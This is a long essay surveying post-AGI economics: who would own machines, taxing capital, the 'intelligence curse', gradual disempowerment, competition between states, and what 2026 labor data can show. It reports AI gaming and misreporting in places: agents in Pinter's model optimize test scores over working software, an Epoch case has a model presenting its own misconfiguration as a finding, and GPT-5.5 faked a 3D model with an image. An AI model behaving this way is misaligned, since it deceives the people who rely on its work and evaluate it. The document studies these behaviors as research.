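Even if nobody could earn a living by working after AGI, people could live on income from machines. They could own the machines, or governments could tax the owners and share out the proceeds. But both options depend on people's legal rights and political power, which they have so far held only in economies that needed their work.

### Who would own the machines

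Factory owners today can't keep everything their factories earn, because they have to pay workers, who can quit. In *Machine intelligence and capital*, the AI researcher Christiano points out that machines, unlike people, can usually be owned and controlled by whoever produces them. After AGI, nearly all income could therefore go to owners.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, work out who those owners would be. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth keeps concentrating because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when the rich built more machines, there weren't enough workers to use them, so machines earned less and wages rose. That would no longer happen if machines needed no workers. Wealth would then go increasingly to families and foundations that started out rich, saved the most, took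 enough risk to grow quickly without going bankrupt, and stopped their heirs from spending the money.

Ownership is already very unequal. Take the economy of 100 people from the first section, in which each worker originally earned 0.6. Suppose machines raise output from 100 to 1,000, wages disappear, and shareholders receive everything in proportion to American households' stock ownership in 2023:

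| Group, by wealth | Share of stocks | Income per person |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 540 |
| Next 9% | 39% | 43 |
| Next 40% | 6% | 1.5 |
| Poorest half | 1% | 0.2 |

The average person in the poorest half would get a third of the old wage, even though the economy had grown tenfold. The 42% of Americans who own no stock would get nothing.

Many people in the poorer half of Americans own homes, which make up about half of that group's wealth. Trammell and Patel don't expect ordinary homes to earn much in an automated economy, because a house in Kansas City doesn't help produce robots. They may be right about income, but a family that owns its home doesn't have to outbid anyone for a place to live.

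Small investors may also miss out on the fastest-growing firms. Private firms, whose shares ordinary people can't easily buy, held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. People in countries without AI companies could do even worse. Poor countries have caught up by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive, and Trammell and Patel expect this to stop working. Income from natural resources wouldn't make up for the loss soon, because it is only about 5% of world income and foreigners own much of the resources in developing countries.

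Albrecht argues in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that this picture is too extreme, because investors stop adding machines once the return no longer covers wear and tear plus the 3% to 5% a year they want for waiting. Rapid progress makes equipment obsolete sooner, which raises the return investors need. Owners might then receive, say, 70% of income instead of all of it. In the example, workers would share the other 300, which is five times what they earned at the start.

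### Taxing the owners

Even if wages disappeared, a modest tax could replace them. If the government in the example took 10% of output and divided it equally, everyone would receive 1.0, two-thirds more than the old wage. If output had stayed at 100, replacing wages would have taken 60% of it. Redistribution is much easier if AGI makes the economy much larger.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, doubt that governments would equalize wealth. They cite a history of inequality in which only total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics brought large reductions. But people could have enough to live on without such large reductions, since the 10% tax would leave the richest person in the example with 487. Trammell and Patel think democracies would find redistribution easier than they do now, because they would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to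 encourage hard work.

The bigger problem is that capital can move. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. She leaves her old machines where they are and invests all her profits in the other country. She will have twice as much capital there as in the high-tax country after about eight years if the return is 5% a year, or after about seven months if it is 100%. Robots that don't need local workers could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or space. A capital tax would therefore require nearly every country to cooperate, and a tax haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow other countries and ignore their sanctions.

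Land can't be moved abroad to avoid a tax. If natural resources earn 5% of total income, a tax that took all of it would pay each person 0.5 in the example, almost as much as the old wage. Trammell and Patel point out that this wouldn't be enough to limit inequality, but it could do much to keep people fed.

Taxing capital too early is also a problem, because fewer machines mean lower wages while machines still need workers. If savers insist on 4% after tax, a 50% tax on capital income means a machine has to earn 8% before anyone will build it. Albrecht concludes that such taxes would hurt workers for as long as their work still mattered. Governments could avoid this harm by waiting until wages had collapsed, but by then the owners might be powerful enough to block the tax.

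### Why governments might stop sharing

A government funded by taxes on its citizens gains when they are healthy, educated and free to start businesses. Drago and Laine argue that a government funded by taxes on AI companies would gain more by helping those companies build data centers than by helping its citizens. They call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to be poor and badly governed. They expect the intelligence curse to be stronger, because AI doesn't run out and can also replace the soldiers and officials whom oil-rich rulers still need.

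In their account of gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve people largely because they depend on people's work. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and even a dictator has to keep the security forces content. If AI systems took over these jobs, a government could ignore the people who used to do them, and better surveillance might let it stop a revolt before it started. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it regardless of what happened to people.

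A basic income wouldn't restore the leverage citizens have when their taxes fund the government, because people who live on its payments have nothing to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think redistribution would only make the state, rather than the economy, responsible for protecting people, just when the state was losing its own reasons to protect them.

States already support many people who will never work again, such as pensioners and people with severe disabilities, so people's usefulness can't be the only reason states support them. But those people have working relatives who vote, and most workers expect to need a pension themselves. There has not yet been a welfare state in which hardly anyone works.

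*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is questionable because AI companies rely on courts, power grids and international trade, so a serious breakdown of institutions would probably slow them down too. However, a government could neglect its citizens for decades while still maintaining what AI companies need.

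Trammell and Patel suggest that people the economy doesn't need might have another kind of leverage, the ability to do a lot of damage, for instance with an engineered virus. They think a society could keep this power widely shared but at a safer level. One of Kulveit's co-authors objected in the comments that viruses threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, it would also give the state a reason to want fewer people or to confine them.

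### What oil states show

Oil states offer some evidence on whether rulers are more generous when they fear their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each of them since the 1970s. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, in which deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they fear a revolt, and Oman's sultan spent his first years in power fighting a rebellion.

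This kind of leverage has worked at least once. Drago and Laine doubt it would work after AGI, because a ruler with constant surveillance and armed drones would have less to fear and could cut the payments once the danger had passed.

Norway is the best example of a country sharing its resource wealth. By 2025 its oil fund held more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already quite democratic avoided this decline. This is encouraging for people in established democracies with large AI companies, but much less so for people elsewhere.

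Even Norway is an imperfect model. Its government aims to spend about 3% of the country's oil fund each year, or roughly $9,000 a person, and gets about 30% of its revenue from oil. Norwegians still have to work, and the state still needs them to. Norway can also tax oil companies' profits at 78% because oil fields can't be moved, whereas a country that taxed data centers at that rate would probably lose them to other countries.

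Researchers also disagree about whether the resource curse exists. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte argued in 2008 that the usual studies had cause and effect reversed, since badly run countries fail to develop other industries and end up dependent on oil. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and found that oil and minerals had not made countries less democratic over the long run. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil fields from foreign companies and kept far more of the profits. If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger comes from money that flows straight to the government, and a state would use the same kind of money to finance a basic income from AI.

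Drago and Laine's example of the Democratic Republic of Congo shows how hard it is to separate causes. The country has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals and is among the poorest in the world. But untapped minerals provide no income, and the World Bank blames the poverty on war, political upheaval and authoritarian rule.

Oman and Norway refute the claim that a government with a source of income other than its people always neglects them. They are weaker evidence that AGI would be safe, because every oil state has needed human soldiers and officials.

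### How owners could lose their share peacefully

People might lose their property even if no government took it. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of Europe's wealth and ran its governments, so they were well placed to buy the new factories. But within one or two centuries they had lost their dominance, in many countries without violence. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge argues that the same could happen to today's owners of capital.

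The new wealth came from factories and railways, which newcomers often built up from small loans by reinvesting their profits, so landowners had no easy way to buy a share of all of it. Investors today have a similar problem, because no index fund covers every start-up. Shareholders also know much less about a company than its managers do, and the gap would be wider if the managers were AI systems.

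Millidge adds that small losses to newcomers compound. If existing owners capture 99% of the wealth in each round of growth and newcomers get 1%, the original owners' share halves after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks existing owners capture less than half of new value. If they captured half and each round replaced the whole capital stock, the original owners would hold an eighth of the wealth after three rounds.

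But the newcomers who displaced the landowners were people too. AI systems could displace owners in the same way only if they could own things. If every firm had to have a human owner, a successful AI-run start-up would make its owner rich, and people as a group would lose nothing, although many individuals might. Millidge similarly wants to prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. He sees little commercial reason to build them, since he thinks obedient systems are more useful.

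He also expects most people to become much richer while their share shrinks. In a reply to *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, one reader argued that a peaceful decline of this kind need not be bad if one also cares about the AI systems that gain.

### Owners who spend and owners who don't

Owners who captured a fair share of every new industry could still fall behind by spending more than their rivals, as people did in the earlier example of the mathematics charity. Suppose people and a group of AI-run funds start with equal wealth and earn the same return. People spend 2% of their wealth each year, while the funds reinvest everything. The return cancels out of the comparison, so after t years people's wealth, as a fraction of the funds', is

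e^(−0.02 × t)

This is one half after about 35 years and 14% after 100. A larger gap in spending, or a higher return for the funds, speeds up the decline:

| Yearly gap in growth | Time until people have half as much as the funds | People's wealth relative to the funds' after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 years | 61% |
| 2% | 35 years | 14% |
| 5% | 14 years | 0.7% |

People would not necessarily get poorer. If both groups earned 5% a year, people's wealth would grow by about 3% a year and be 20 times as large after a century. Funds that started with very little, as that charity did, would also take much longer to catch up.

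The calculation assumes that people's spending rises in step with their wealth. If they instead kept spending the same amount as in the first year, it would be a shrinking fraction of their wealth. With a return of 5%, the ratio of their wealth to the funds' would then level off at about 60%. People could therefore keep competition from driving their share to zero, but only by holding back their spending as they got richer.

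A yearly tax of 2% on the funds' wealth would also stop the relative decline, even if the government wasted the money. To slow down big savers, Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring individuals to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as US law already requires of foundations. But the funds could avoid both measures by moving to a country without them, and that country would then grow faster than its neighbors.

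### Can a state that supports people compete?

At a July 2025 workshop on the world after AGI, Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented a pessimistic argument about this problem that he had developed with Allan Dafoe. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) records the argument, which applies the idea of selection to states. A society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, so a seemingly harmless technology can make people worse off if it gives an advantage to institutions that treat them badly.

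Drago and Laine summarize examples that MacInnes and his colleagues found in ancient history. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so small elites in chariots dominated the battlefield and held power. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and inequality fell.

After AGI, a state that provided for its people would fall behind one that didn't, as in the earlier robot example, but the gap could be modest. Suppose one state reinvests everything and grows by 30% a year, while another gives a tenth of its output to its citizens and grows by 27%. If their economies start out the same size, the second will be 37% smaller than the first after twenty years. Whether the second state survives depends on how large an advantage an attacker needs to defeat it.

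Liam Patell, of the research group GovAI, replied directly in a talk that used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when successful ones multiply. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he argued that citizens' welfare can survive under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. For example, each state might support its citizens for as long as the other does. A state that stopped would gain nothing, because its rival would stop too.

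Such a bargain would be harder to keep among many states. If each state independently had a 90% chance of keeping it for a decade, the chance that all of them kept it would be 81% with two states and 12% with twenty. Patell's result and MacInnes's are compatible, since MacInnes claimed only that welfare can erode if competition is fierce enough. We don't yet know how fierce competition would be after AGI.

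Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked whether good values can compete. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes the rivals he imagined, which he called "locusts" and which want to use all resources to replicate as fast as possible. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, a longer version, he looks for ways good values are at an inherent disadvantage.

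One hopeful reply is that good agents could copy the locusts' strategy, growing as fast as possible now and enjoying the results later. According to Schaeffer's notes, this might fail for many reasons. One, as the 2% example shows, is that people have to eat in the meantime. The usual solution is to prevent or limit the competition, for instance through binding agreements.

A reader of Carlsmith's talk on the Effective Altruism Forum was less worried, and put the chance that defense would be easier than attack in space at perhaps 80%. The reader therefore expected locusts to destroy only about 20% of the future's value. The 80% is a guess, but the reasoning also applies on Earth. If defense is easy enough, a state can fall behind its rivals and still keep what it has.

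David Duvenaud, who co-organized the workshop and co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, left thinking that nobody had described a plausible way for human interests to survive. He thought the best plan was still to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold."

### Whether markets can restrain misaligned AI

Property is also worth less if the machines don't do what their owners want. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies whether market prices would make them do so. In his model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents that value the firm's profit but also a score the owner doesn't care about. For example, an agent might spend some capacity on passing performance tests instead of writing software that works. The owner knows this but can't prevent it.

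Prices somewhat discourage such diversion. When agents divert capacity, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labor, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labor makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable. Suppose the number of workers is fixed and output is proportional to the square root of useful AI work. If agents divert half their capacity, one more unit of useful work is worth 41% more than before, so agents have a stronger reason to provide it.

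Pinter then assumes that diversion raises the risk of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output but leaves the agents' scores untouched. Suppose the disaster would destroy 60% of output, and diverting half of all capacity raises its probability from zero to 50%. The expected value of useful work then falls by 30%, which cancels the 41% gain. He proves that such an economy can have more than one equilibrium, because the more diversion agents expect, the higher the risk and the less useful work is worth to them. Diversion can therefore stay low if agents expect it to be low, or high if they expect it to be high.

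Pinter also shows that, under stated conditions, firms build too much AI capacity because each ignores the risk it creates for the others. A small coordinated cut would then make people better off. In an example with two industries, however, expanding AI in one of them reduces total diversion, so a cut there would do harm. Using plausible values supplied by leading AI models, Pinter found a single equilibrium with fairly little diversion. He treats this result as exploratory, and it is weak evidence about how real AI agents will behave.

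The model is of limited use for studying the world after AGI because, in its basic version, prices restrain the agents through human wages. If machines could do every job, firms would no longer need workers to complement their AI systems, and this restraint would disappear unless something else scarce, such as land, had the same effect. Pinter also assumes that people own all the firms, so his results can't show whether people would keep owning them.

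### What would make ownership last

A shareholder's claim is worth something only if somebody will enforce it against a manager, company or government that does not want to pay. People now staff the courts and police forces that enforce these claims. If AI systems replaced them, owners would need to know that those systems would uphold a ruling even against the officials who command them. A constitutional right to AI income would not be enough, because a government that controlled all the enforcers could ignore it.

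Owners would also have to be able to inspect, redirect and replace the AI systems that ran their property. Pinter finds that spending more on checking AI agents doesn't always help, because it raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable. But moving a little money from new AI capacity to checking can help, because it reduces diversion without sacrificing useful output. Firms might not do this voluntarily, since some of the benefit goes to their rivals. Owners would also need laws to stop AI systems from acquiring assets of their own.

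Finally, a country that stopped supporting people must not gain enough over its rivals to overturn the arrangement. Other countries would have to notice quickly and respond, or be able to defend themselves against its larger economy. Trammell and Patel have a "tenuous hope" that AI could help by monitoring agreements better than people can and making threats of punishment more credible.

A promise of an income that always covered food, housing and medicine would be easier to keep than a promise of a tenth of all output. The basic income would probably cost a shrinking share of a growing economy, so a rival would gain less and less by abolishing it. A tenth of output would cost the same share forever, giving any rival that refused to pay it a lasting advantage. But with only the basic income, people would control an ever smaller part of the economy.

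## What can today's data show about the long run?

Optimists and pessimists about human work both cite the latest figures on AI and jobs, but they disagree about a future economy. A figure is evidence for one side only if we would be more likely to see it if that side were right. A fall in hiring this year, for example, might be about as likely whether people eventually keep their place in the economy or lose it.

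### How much paid work AI can do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could complete 240 freelance projects, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analyses. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

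In October 2025 the best agent had a rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November its successor, Fable 5.2, reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Gradual improvement in ability can produce a rise this steep. Suppose a project has 20 parts and the client rejects it if any part is bad. An agent that gets each part right 83% of the time will complete 2.4% of projects, and one that gets each part right 96% of the time will complete 44%. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found gradual improvement when experienced workers rated AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. The improvement was spread across many kinds of work, with little sign of abrupt jumps in a few.

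A score of 100% on the index would still fall short of AGI, because Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that involve dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The rising scores are good evidence that AI will soon be able to do much more computer work. But Restrepo and Barnett both assume that machines can do everything, so faster progress toward such machines doesn't help us choose between their predictions about wages.

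Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which includes designing graphics and planning research. In the latest round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop after their first attempt.

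Two models averaged 65% in the October round of Epoch's test, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if a person had submitted it. A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that AI can take over 65% of the job. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. However, Fable 5.1 usually made basic charts correctly on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

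### Why doing a task is not replacing a worker

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) notes that US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet hospitals are short of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, explain them to others and sign the report. Meanwhile, an aging population needs more scans.

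Even when AI can do a whole project, it may not be cheaper than a professional. In the July tests, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. If every attempt had cost that much, its 15.8% success rate would have meant a cost of about $950 per acceptable project, compared with an average of $633 for a professional. At a 41.3% success rate and the same spending per attempt, the cost would fall to about $360. Employers could save more by giving AI only the kinds of projects it does well, but they would still have to check the results.

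Checking the work is also hard to automate. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built for the index passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D but used an image generator to fake a picture of it, and a judge had to open the 3D model to notice.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produced. Human attention now limits how much the agents can get done, so people build tools to monitor them. Checking the agents' work is a reason to employ people for now, but it would stop being one if AI learned to check other AI systems reliably.

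The price of robots is the main obstacle to automating physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. They can compete with people on cost in only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. It would reach 10% sooner if AI made robots much cheaper to design and build.

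In Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a fifth of workers said that AI now does all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The survey doesn't show whether the people who used to do those tasks lost their jobs or moved to other work.

### What has happened to jobs

Total US employment has changed little. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, and unemployment was 4.0%, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). But Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may be slowing hiring without raising unemployment.

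The best-known evidence of an effect uses data from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations by how many of their tasks language models could affect and compared them before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

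Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people in the exposed occupations have 19% fewer jobs than if their employment had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs, and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose by 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

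Other sources also point to weak hiring. Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations because people take longer to find new jobs, not because they lose jobs faster. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. Firms can shrink this way for years without firing anyone, so the number of layoffs may badly understate how many workers they have stopped needing.

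The results for new graduates differ but are compatible. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, finds that employment among the new graduates most exposed to AI initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared either with earlier summers or with other groups. But unemployment figures don't capture moves into worse jobs, since a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now waits tables counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu's main results also cover recent graduates as a whole, so they could miss losses among the most exposed.

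### Did AI cause the decline?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap, but they give several reasons to suspect that it did. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations or account for remote work. It is also larger where people use AI to automate tasks, which interest rates would not explain.

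But they also report evidence against this explanation. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires. Exposed and less exposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations.

In Denmark, researchers can link surveys of chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) finds that most employers in exposed occupations have introduced chatbots and workers report being more productive, but neither earnings nor recorded hours have changed as a result. An earlier paper from the same project, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects larger than 2% after two years, even in early-career jobs. According to Karger and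 colleagues, Danish data do show a decline in early-career employment like the American one, but it is no stronger at firms that adopted AI. If AI had caused the decline, one would expect it to be steeper at those firms.

That expectation can be wrong. Suppose firms that adopt AI hire 10% fewer young people. Their competitors might also hire 10% fewer, because they are losing customers to the adopters or waiting to see what AI will soon be able to do. A comparison of the two groups would then show no effect, even though AI caused the whole decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing more exposed occupations with less exposed ones. But in that comparison, anything else that hurts young office workers can look like an effect of AI.

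Researchers also disagree about whether AI affects jobs or pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment has adjusted but base pay hasn't. By contrast, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, finds that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations, mostly among low earners, with no detectable change in employment. Its data cover 321 occupations up to 2025. The two studies use different age groups and measures of exposure, so both could be right, but neither result is firm enough yet to support a long-run forecast.

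Even if AI caused the entire 19% gap, young people might move into new occupations, as displaced workers have done before, or the losses might spread to experienced workers as AI improves. The present data fit both outcomes, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not predict which will happen.

### How long adaptation could take

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects change to be slow. In July 2026 he told one of the largest AI conferences that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, compares AI to electricity. After scientists discovered the principles of electricity, its effect on the economy still depended on inventors turning it into useful products and on firms adopting those products and reorganizing around them. He calls this view "AI as normal technology," though by "normal" he means something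 on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

The Danish results fit this account well. Employers there adopted chatbots quickly and gave workers new tasks, such as overseeing AI, but pay and hours stayed the same. People can start using a chatbot in a day, but a hospital or court may need years to change who is responsible for what.

Narayanan thinks the argument holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. The argument is also about how quickly the economy adapts. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, but they eventually replaced their steam engines. If adaptation is slow, we should expect stable employment in 2026 even if people end up with little work in 2076.

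### The elasticity of substitution and the labor share

In the economic models, AI's effect on wages depends heavily on how easily machines can replace people. Autor and Kausik estimate an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 0.92 for the United States and about 0.72 for eleven other industrialized countries. They cite earlier studies that put it between 0.5 and 1.5. If the elasticity stayed below one forever, people would remain necessary.

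But these estimates cover all kinds of capital, including buildings and trucks, and the US data end in 2019. They don't measure how well AI replaces people, so we can't compare them with Yango's thresholds for AI.

An elasticity measured today could also be accurate and still not show that machines are about to replace workers. Suppose each workshop pays $10 an hour for a machine and $40 for its operator. A fully automatic machine would cost $200 an hour, compared with $50 for the two together, so nobody buys one. Every workshop has one operator per machine whatever the wage, so an economist would estimate an elasticity of zero. The automatic machine could become 70% cheaper, at $60 an hour, without changing the data. But at $49, every workshop would switch unless its operator accepted $39 or less.

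Robots may already be able to do three-quarters of physical tasks but be too expensive for nearly all of them. To predict when employers will switch to robots, we need to know the cost of machines they aren't using yet, and data on current production doesn't include it.

The labor share is easier to measure but hard to interpret. Autor and Kausik report that it fell from 67.8% of US output in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, or about 0.3 percentage points a year. This decline came before ChatGPT, and economists have blamed globalization, weaker unions, an aging population and the growth of dominant firms, as well as technology. The record low in 2026 could therefore just continue the old trend. At that pace, the share would reach zero in about 200 years. A much faster fall would be better evidence that AI was replacing workers, though wages could still be rising.

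### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus used economic trends to test whether growth was about to accelerate sharply. He reasoned that if computers can easily replace other inputs, their falling price should have measurable effects long before growth takes off. Productivity should grow faster and faster, capital should receive a rising share of income, and computers and software should make up a growing share of the capital stock.

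Most of his tests came out negative. Capital's share of income was rising, as his hypothesis predicted, but so slowly that he put any singularity about a century away. Since then, labor's share has kept falling, so capital's has kept rising, but the Foundation for American Innovation found no lasting break in the trend of US growth.

These tests work best if AI changes the economy gradually. In the workshop example, they would have detected nothing until the automatic machine cost less than $50. Even with clear signs of a singularity, we couldn't predict what would happen to workers, because growth could speed up and capital's share could rise whether wages were climbing or collapsing.

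### What interest rates can reveal

Investors have money at stake, so their forecasts may be more careful than answers to a survey. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. A standard formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption

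where impatience is how much people prefer having things now, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. If impatience is 1% a year and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%. Expected growth of 30% gives 31%.

In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used inflation-linked bonds and survey forecasts to confirm that long-term real interest rates rise when people expect faster growth. They point out that a serious risk of human extinction would also raise rates, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to use the money. In a 2023 essay, they concluded from low long-term rates that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years, whether it sped up growth or caused extinction.

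Rates are a weak signal, however, when investors think a boom is possible but unlikely. Suppose growth will either stay at 2% for 30 years or jump to 30% for the last ten of them. With the same impatience and γ, the formula gives these yearly rates on a 30-year bond:

| Probability of the boom | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

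A 10% chance of explosive growth adds only a third of a percentage point to interest rates, because a bond is worth most to investors if the growth doesn't come and they still need the money. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth nearly certain, but they are also consistent with investors giving it a 10% chance.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi report that long-term bond yields fell on average around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, this means investors came to expect slower growth in consumption, or came to think extreme outcomes such as extinction or extraordinary abundance were less likely. Few major models came out in those two years, however. A release also moves prices only if it surprises investors, so yields can fall after a good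 model if investors had expected a better one.

The formula also treats everyone as one average consumer. If savers expected AI to enrich its owners while their own wages disappeared, they would save more, which would push rates down. A fall in yields could therefore mean that investors doubt AI will do much or that many of them fear it will take their jobs. High rates would also be ambiguous, because either a boom that everyone shared or a risk of extinction would produce them.

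### How much should stable employment change anyone's mind?

Suppose you think it equally likely that people will remain necessary to the economy in the long run and that they won't. You then learn that employment is stable this year. If people will stay necessary, the chance of seeing this might be 90%. If they won't, it might still be 80%, because AI can't yet do most jobs and firms adapt slowly. The probability that people will stay necessary is now

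(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

So the news should change your estimate by only three percentage points. A sharp drop in employment would be more informative. It has a 10% chance in one case and a 20% chance in the other, so it would lower your estimate from 50% to 33%.

More years of stable employment would only slowly raise the estimate that people have a lasting place in the economy. If each year were independent evidence of the same strength, it would take 19 years to raise the estimate from 50% to 90%. The years aren't independent, because machines still can't do most jobs, and that alone could explain stable employment in all 19. The 80% chance of seeing stable employment even if people have no lasting place would also have to fall as AI improved. If machines had been able to do every job cheaply for decades, stable employment would be much harder to explain unless people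 had a lasting place.

It makes more sense to look at jobs that machines can already do entirely, and do better and more cheaply than people. Suppose there is a 70% chance that people would keep such jobs if they have a lasting place in the economy, and a 10% chance if they don't. Finding people still in those jobs would then raise a 50% belief that they have a lasting place to 88%. Chess players still have work, though spectators pay specifically to see people play. A small example on the other side is Epoch, where staff began handing basic charts to AI once it was good enough.

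Such cases are still rare, and a single industry without people isn't evidence that the whole economy will go the same way, because workers who lose one job may find a better one elsewhere. Evidence from many industries over several years would be more convincing, especially if AI had already reached all the other work those workers could move to. The table lists observations that could distinguish the two views, grouped by the claim about people's place in the economy that each one tests.

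| Observation | Would favor people keeping a place | Would favor exclusion | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output when workers strike or leave a highly automated industry | Drops sharply | Barely changes | Necessity |
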